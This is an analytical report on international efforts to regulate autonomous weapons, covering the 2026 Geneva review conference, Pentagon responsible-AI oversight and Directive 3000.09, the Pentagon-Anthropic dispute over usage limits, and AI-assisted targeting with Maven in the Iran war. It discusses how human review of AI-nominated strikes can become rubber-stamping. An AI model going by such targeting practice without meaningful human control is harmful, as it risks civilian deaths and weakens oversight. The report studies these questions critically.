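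Russia's argument about definitions is stronger than Tucker's story suggested. Autonomy is a set of capabilities that engineers can add to many systems, not a single type of weapon like a landmine or a cluster bomb. Breaking Defense pointed out that a broad enough definition would include landmines, which go off without a human decision, and that the American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems already have modes in which a computer picks targets and fires. A government that accepted a ban before it knew the definition might unintentionally give up its air defences.

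Russia's other arguments have become less convincing. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely, so it is hard to maintain that there is nothing to regulate. The concern about civilian technology is legitimate but manageable. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, and governments banned their military use while letting industry continue under declarations and inspections. Russia's diplomats have also hinted at a simpler reason for opposing a treaty. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes one who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

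### Three years of work on a draft

Until 2023 the expert group lost much of its work each year and had to start almost from the beginning, because anything that had not won consensus by the last night of the second week was dropped. The parties then gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The three-year mandate let the group keep working on a single text.

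WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of that draft rose from just over 40 at the start of the group's March 2026 meeting to more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September, its chair later told a preparatory meeting at the United Nations. According to Human Rights Watch, the report no longer mentioned ethics or the design and development of the weapons, and it referred only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts had covered all international law. It also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those terms mattered to the argument about accountability, because an investigator who cannot trace why a weapon fired will struggle to say who was at fault. Human Rights Watch did not say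 which cuts Russia had wanted and which the United States had wanted.

Still, the report described the weapons in language everyone could accept and affirmed that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. In September, the United States therefore allowed a term that its delegates had refused in March, although only in a nonbinding report.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

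The parties met in Geneva from Monday 16 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty, to be finished within a year. By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters put the number at around 100.

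Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Swissinfo's account, reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. Farge attributes those objections to Russia alone. Diplomats argued for hours on the last night over a few words.

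The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding.

The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, while the Swiss foreign ministry called the same result "a significant step forward". Both descriptions are defensible. The seven countries had come for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, almost 100 states wanted binding rules, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. By those standards, the conference failed. But the old mandate was about to run out, and the parties could have left without agreeing on anything. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

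Comparing the two mandates gives a fairer measure of progress. In 2023 the parties asked only for elements of an instrument, and now they have agreed to work on the instrument itself. That is progress, but not much for three years' work. Both mandates leave open whether the instrument would be legally binding, and both require consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The people describing the outcome also had reasons for their choice of words. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the conference, and a verdict of failure helps campaigners who want to take the talks elsewhere. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

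Treaty supporters do not have to wait until 2028. The former delegate writing in Just Security pointed out that a majority of the convention's parties can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and thought a majority for this probably already existed. The conference would probably still need consensus to adopt a text, so Russia could veto one even after negotiations began. Negotiating in the General Assembly, or in a separate process run by willing governments, would avoid the veto. The same writer warned that some NATO members might then join a treaty that others stayed out of, leaving allied forces to fight together under different rules.

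## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

The dispute over rules for military AI is partly about values or law, but it also involves factual claims that outsiders can at least partly check. Supporters of a treaty say governments drop voluntary commitments that become inconvenient. American officials say China and Russia take less care with military AI than the United States does. Some scholars think the Geneva talks leave out the systems that armed forces use most.

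### Do voluntary commitments last?

Much of the Political Declaration comes from Pentagon policies, so the Pentagon's record on those policies is a fair test of it. The best evidence is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. It covers six "tenets" of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo, including oversight, testing and monitoring.

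GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including software that identifies targets, processes surveillance or helps commanders make decisions. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). All ten had taken at least one step towards proper governance. The office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

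GAO cautioned that the ten projects it reviewed, out of at least 378, can't show how common these problems are. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may only mean that nobody had decided yet. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that the tenets came from a memo and were not rules. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

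GAO ran its survey from June to August 2025, months before the Pentagon's new AI strategy, and the council had stopped meeting before the change of administration. GAO attributed the gap to competing work, including another AI risk-management effort. The survey suggests that the guidance was already short of staff and attention while Washington was recommending similar practices to other governments. It therefore can't show that new priorities weakened the old guidance, which is how the report is usually read.

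Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the new priorities in the strategy memo he signed on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now also calls the Pentagon, told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where the department expects to find obstacles.

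According to Semafor's summary, Patrick Tucker's Defense One article found the strategy similar to the Biden administration's 2023 version, which also called for quick adoption of the most advanced AI models. But GAO describes the 2023 strategy as supporting responsible AI through better data management, whereas the 2026 memo redefines responsible AI mainly as the use of models without ideological "tuning" or limits on lawful military use.

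#### Is Directive 3000.09 still in force?

Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the January memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The memo's published text does not remove that requirement or mention Directive 3000.09. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still described the directive as setting the requirements for autonomous weapons, and added that the defense secretary must tell Congress within 30 days of any change. In June, Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called 3000.09 the "governing directive" at the panel recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*.

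So the directive still appears to be in force. Human Rights Watch still has grounds for concern, because the senior reviews are Pentagon policy and the new board can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. The memo also orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with it. It is not publicly known whether the board has waived any of the directive's requirements or whether officials have changed the directive to match the memo.

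#### The dispute with Anthropic

The memo also required officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

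The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses, according to Fortune (2026). The principle is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will still be available halfway through an operation. Amodei replied that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Emil Michael, the official in question, said the dispute followed a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. He said the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk. Pentagon officials also insisted that unmanned weapons would always remain under human oversight, The Nation (2026) reported.

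Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026), published just before the ban, cited several people familiar with the dispute who thought the military might need three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto its classified networks. The longer estimate looks about right, since Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported in September that the move was still under way.

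Courts have ruled for both sides. A district judge issued a preliminary injunction for Anthropic in March, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) described another victory for the company in August. In September, judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon, as Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security news site in *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие*. In October, Vincent covered a brief from 17 former officials of both parties, who asked the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

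Treaty supporters can easily overstate what this episode shows. The Pentagon had never promised to do without autonomous weapons, so it broke no commitment by refusing Anthropic's terms. The Congressional Research Service also knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any similar model inside such a weapon. The dispute does show that the department would not let an outsider set a limit that it could not lift itself. Companies' own promises have not been very firm either. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, and that Anthropic loosened its general safety policy during the dispute.

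The record on voluntary commitments is therefore mixed. Directive 3000.09 has lasted since 2012, through three changes of president. The commitments that needed regular meetings and staff did worse. The Political Declaration's working groups stopped, the Pentagon's responsible-AI office is mostly empty, and the United States did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text. A second GAO survey of the same ten projects could show whether practice has changed since January 2026. The Pentagon must also report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. If those reports showed that it had fielded one without the senior reviews, that would be much stronger evidence of a change than the tone of a memo.

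### The contrast with China and Russia

American officials justify voluntary rules partly by contrasting their own openness with their rivals' secrecy. The boldest version in Defense One's coverage appears in Tucker's November 2019 story *SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast*, which reports a speech by Mark Esper, then defense secretary, to a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

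The headline went beyond what Esper said. He said that the Chinese government was exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East, and that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. He did not say that the drones going to the Middle East were the autonomous ones. The headline joined the two claims and dropped the word "advertised". Tucker restored the word in his first sentence, but wrote in his second that Esper had acknowledged the sale of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight".

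Tucker's main example was the Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone with a machine gun, made by the Chinese company Ziyan. Ziyan claimed that it "autonomously performs" complex missions, including "targeted precision strikes". That wording leaves open who picks the target. A drone that flies itself to a target chosen by a person and then fires would be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Tucker also cited a paper by Greg Allen, a Pentagon AI official, who wrote that Ziyan was negotiating to sell an earlier model, the A2, to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but those sales had not gone through. Allen also wrote that China already exported "armed autonomous platforms", but Tucker's story describes no test or recorded attack in which a Chinese drone chose its own target.

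Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics*, on the same speech, was more careful. It reported that Esper had stressed the word "advertised" and interpreted this as a sign that he doubted the makers' claims. It also explained that the claims might still matter because crude autonomous weapons may arrive well before lawful ones. A drone that fires at anything the size and temperature of a person is much easier to build than one that can tell a civilian from a fighter.

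The 2019 story compares Chinese sales material and an arms executive's forecast with American ethical principles. It would be fairer to compare the two countries' policies, and to compare their weapons separately.

The American claim is partly right about published policy. The Daily Wire's *U.S. Promotes International Framework For 'Responsible' Military Use Of AI Technology* quoted Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that neither China nor Russia had publicly stated its procedures for making military AI safe. The United States has published its review process in detail. China has published positions instead of procedures. It supports a ban on a very narrow class of weapons, it endorsed the 2023 REAIM text, and its delegate in Spain called for human control. Russia has mostly published arguments that new rules are unnecessary. However, the American policy,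 Directive 3000.09, does not require a human to approve each attack.

The evidence from weapons is thinner. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that Russia was improving its Iranian-designed attack drones with AI-assisted guidance and targeting. But another speaker knew of no true AI-enabled swarm anywhere in the world, and said that in Ukraine one person might control five or perhaps ten drones at once. A 2026 picture caption in Task & Purpose therefore went too far in saying that China and Russia "have no qualms" about replacing humans with AI. Engineers' examinations of the software in captured drones, or buyers' test results, would be better evidence than brochures of what these weapons do without human control.

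#### How other outlets repeated the stories

Other outlets have carried Defense One's version of this contrast to more readers, and some of the qualifications got lost on the way.

Asia Times reprinted most of the 2019 story, crediting Tucker, and added passages from Breaking Defense. It kept Esper's plea that nobody think he was "overstating the problem" but left out Breaking Defense's doubts about the drones and its reminder that the United States, like most major powers, opposed a broad ban.

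International Business Times retold the 2017 story from Geneva. Its version opened with Tucker's most disputable claim, that Russia had said it would not adhere to any prohibition, and said this had "derailed" the meeting. It kept a long quotation from Russia's statement and the complaints about the chair, but left out the two analysts, one of whom thought Russia's position was more nuanced than it sounded.

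The Daily Wire's article on the Political Declaration quoted the State Department official's remarks to Defense One about seeking support beyond NATO. The remark it attributed to Sullivan is very close to one that Defense One attributed to an unnamed defense official. Officials may have been using the same talking points, or one outlet may have attributed the remark to the wrong person.

All three outlets credited Defense One and quoted it accurately. None mentioned that the United States also opposed a treaty, an omission that began in Defense One's own stories.

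### What talks on autonomous weapons leave out

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the strongest evidence that the Geneva talks cover too little. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* judged this rate of precision strikes to be unprecedented in modern US history.

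The military's main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Shanahan told the panel that it combines about 170 sources of information and uses AI to detect, classify and track objects, with Claude built in as its language model. Software may help find a possible target, but someone then has to nominate it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, decides whether to strike. For a target that appears during the fighting, the whole process can take a few minutes.

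Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Global Security Review added that Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority on targets. If humans did make the final decisions, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven. Anthropic's restriction had the same gap. Dorsey and colleagues note that a ban on fully autonomous weapons might still allow Claude to help choose targets for people to approve.

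Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to say no. Shanahan worried that pressure to find more targets could turn review into rubber-stamping. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked whether seventy seconds or a couple of minutes would be enough. Neither had figures for Iran. Army doctrine leaves Feldstein's question open because it establishes who must approve a strike but not how closely that person looks.

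The scale of AI's role is also less certain than the figure of 13,000 strikes suggests. Feldstein described all of them as conducted with AI assistance, but the White House figure counts targets struck, regardless of how the military found them. Shanahan himself thought it fair to ask how much of Maven is AI and how much is ordinary software for combining data.

The usual example is the strike that destroyed a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. The Arms Control Association said it killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and cited a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The association also reported that the White House called all the targets in the war legitimate, while critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and needless civilian deaths.

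None of this establishes what part, if any, AI played at Minab. If a database still listed the building as a military site, for instance, Maven could have worked as intended and the officer could have approved the strike in good faith. In that case, human control at the last step would not have saved the children, because the mistake would have come earlier. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing who or what nominated the school as a target, how old the intelligence was and how long the review took.

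Defenders of the Geneva talks' narrow focus argue, with good reason, that a treaty needs a subject governments can define. Governments have struggled for years to define even autonomous weapons, and adding every program that sorts intelligence would probably make agreement harder. The UN General Assembly has also begun to discuss military AI more broadly, with resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and the Political Declaration and the REAIM texts already cover targeting software. But those texts are all voluntary. So even if the Geneva talks produce a treaty in 2028, the systems that did most to shape the war in Iran would still fall under the existing law of war and whatever extra rules each military chooses to keep.
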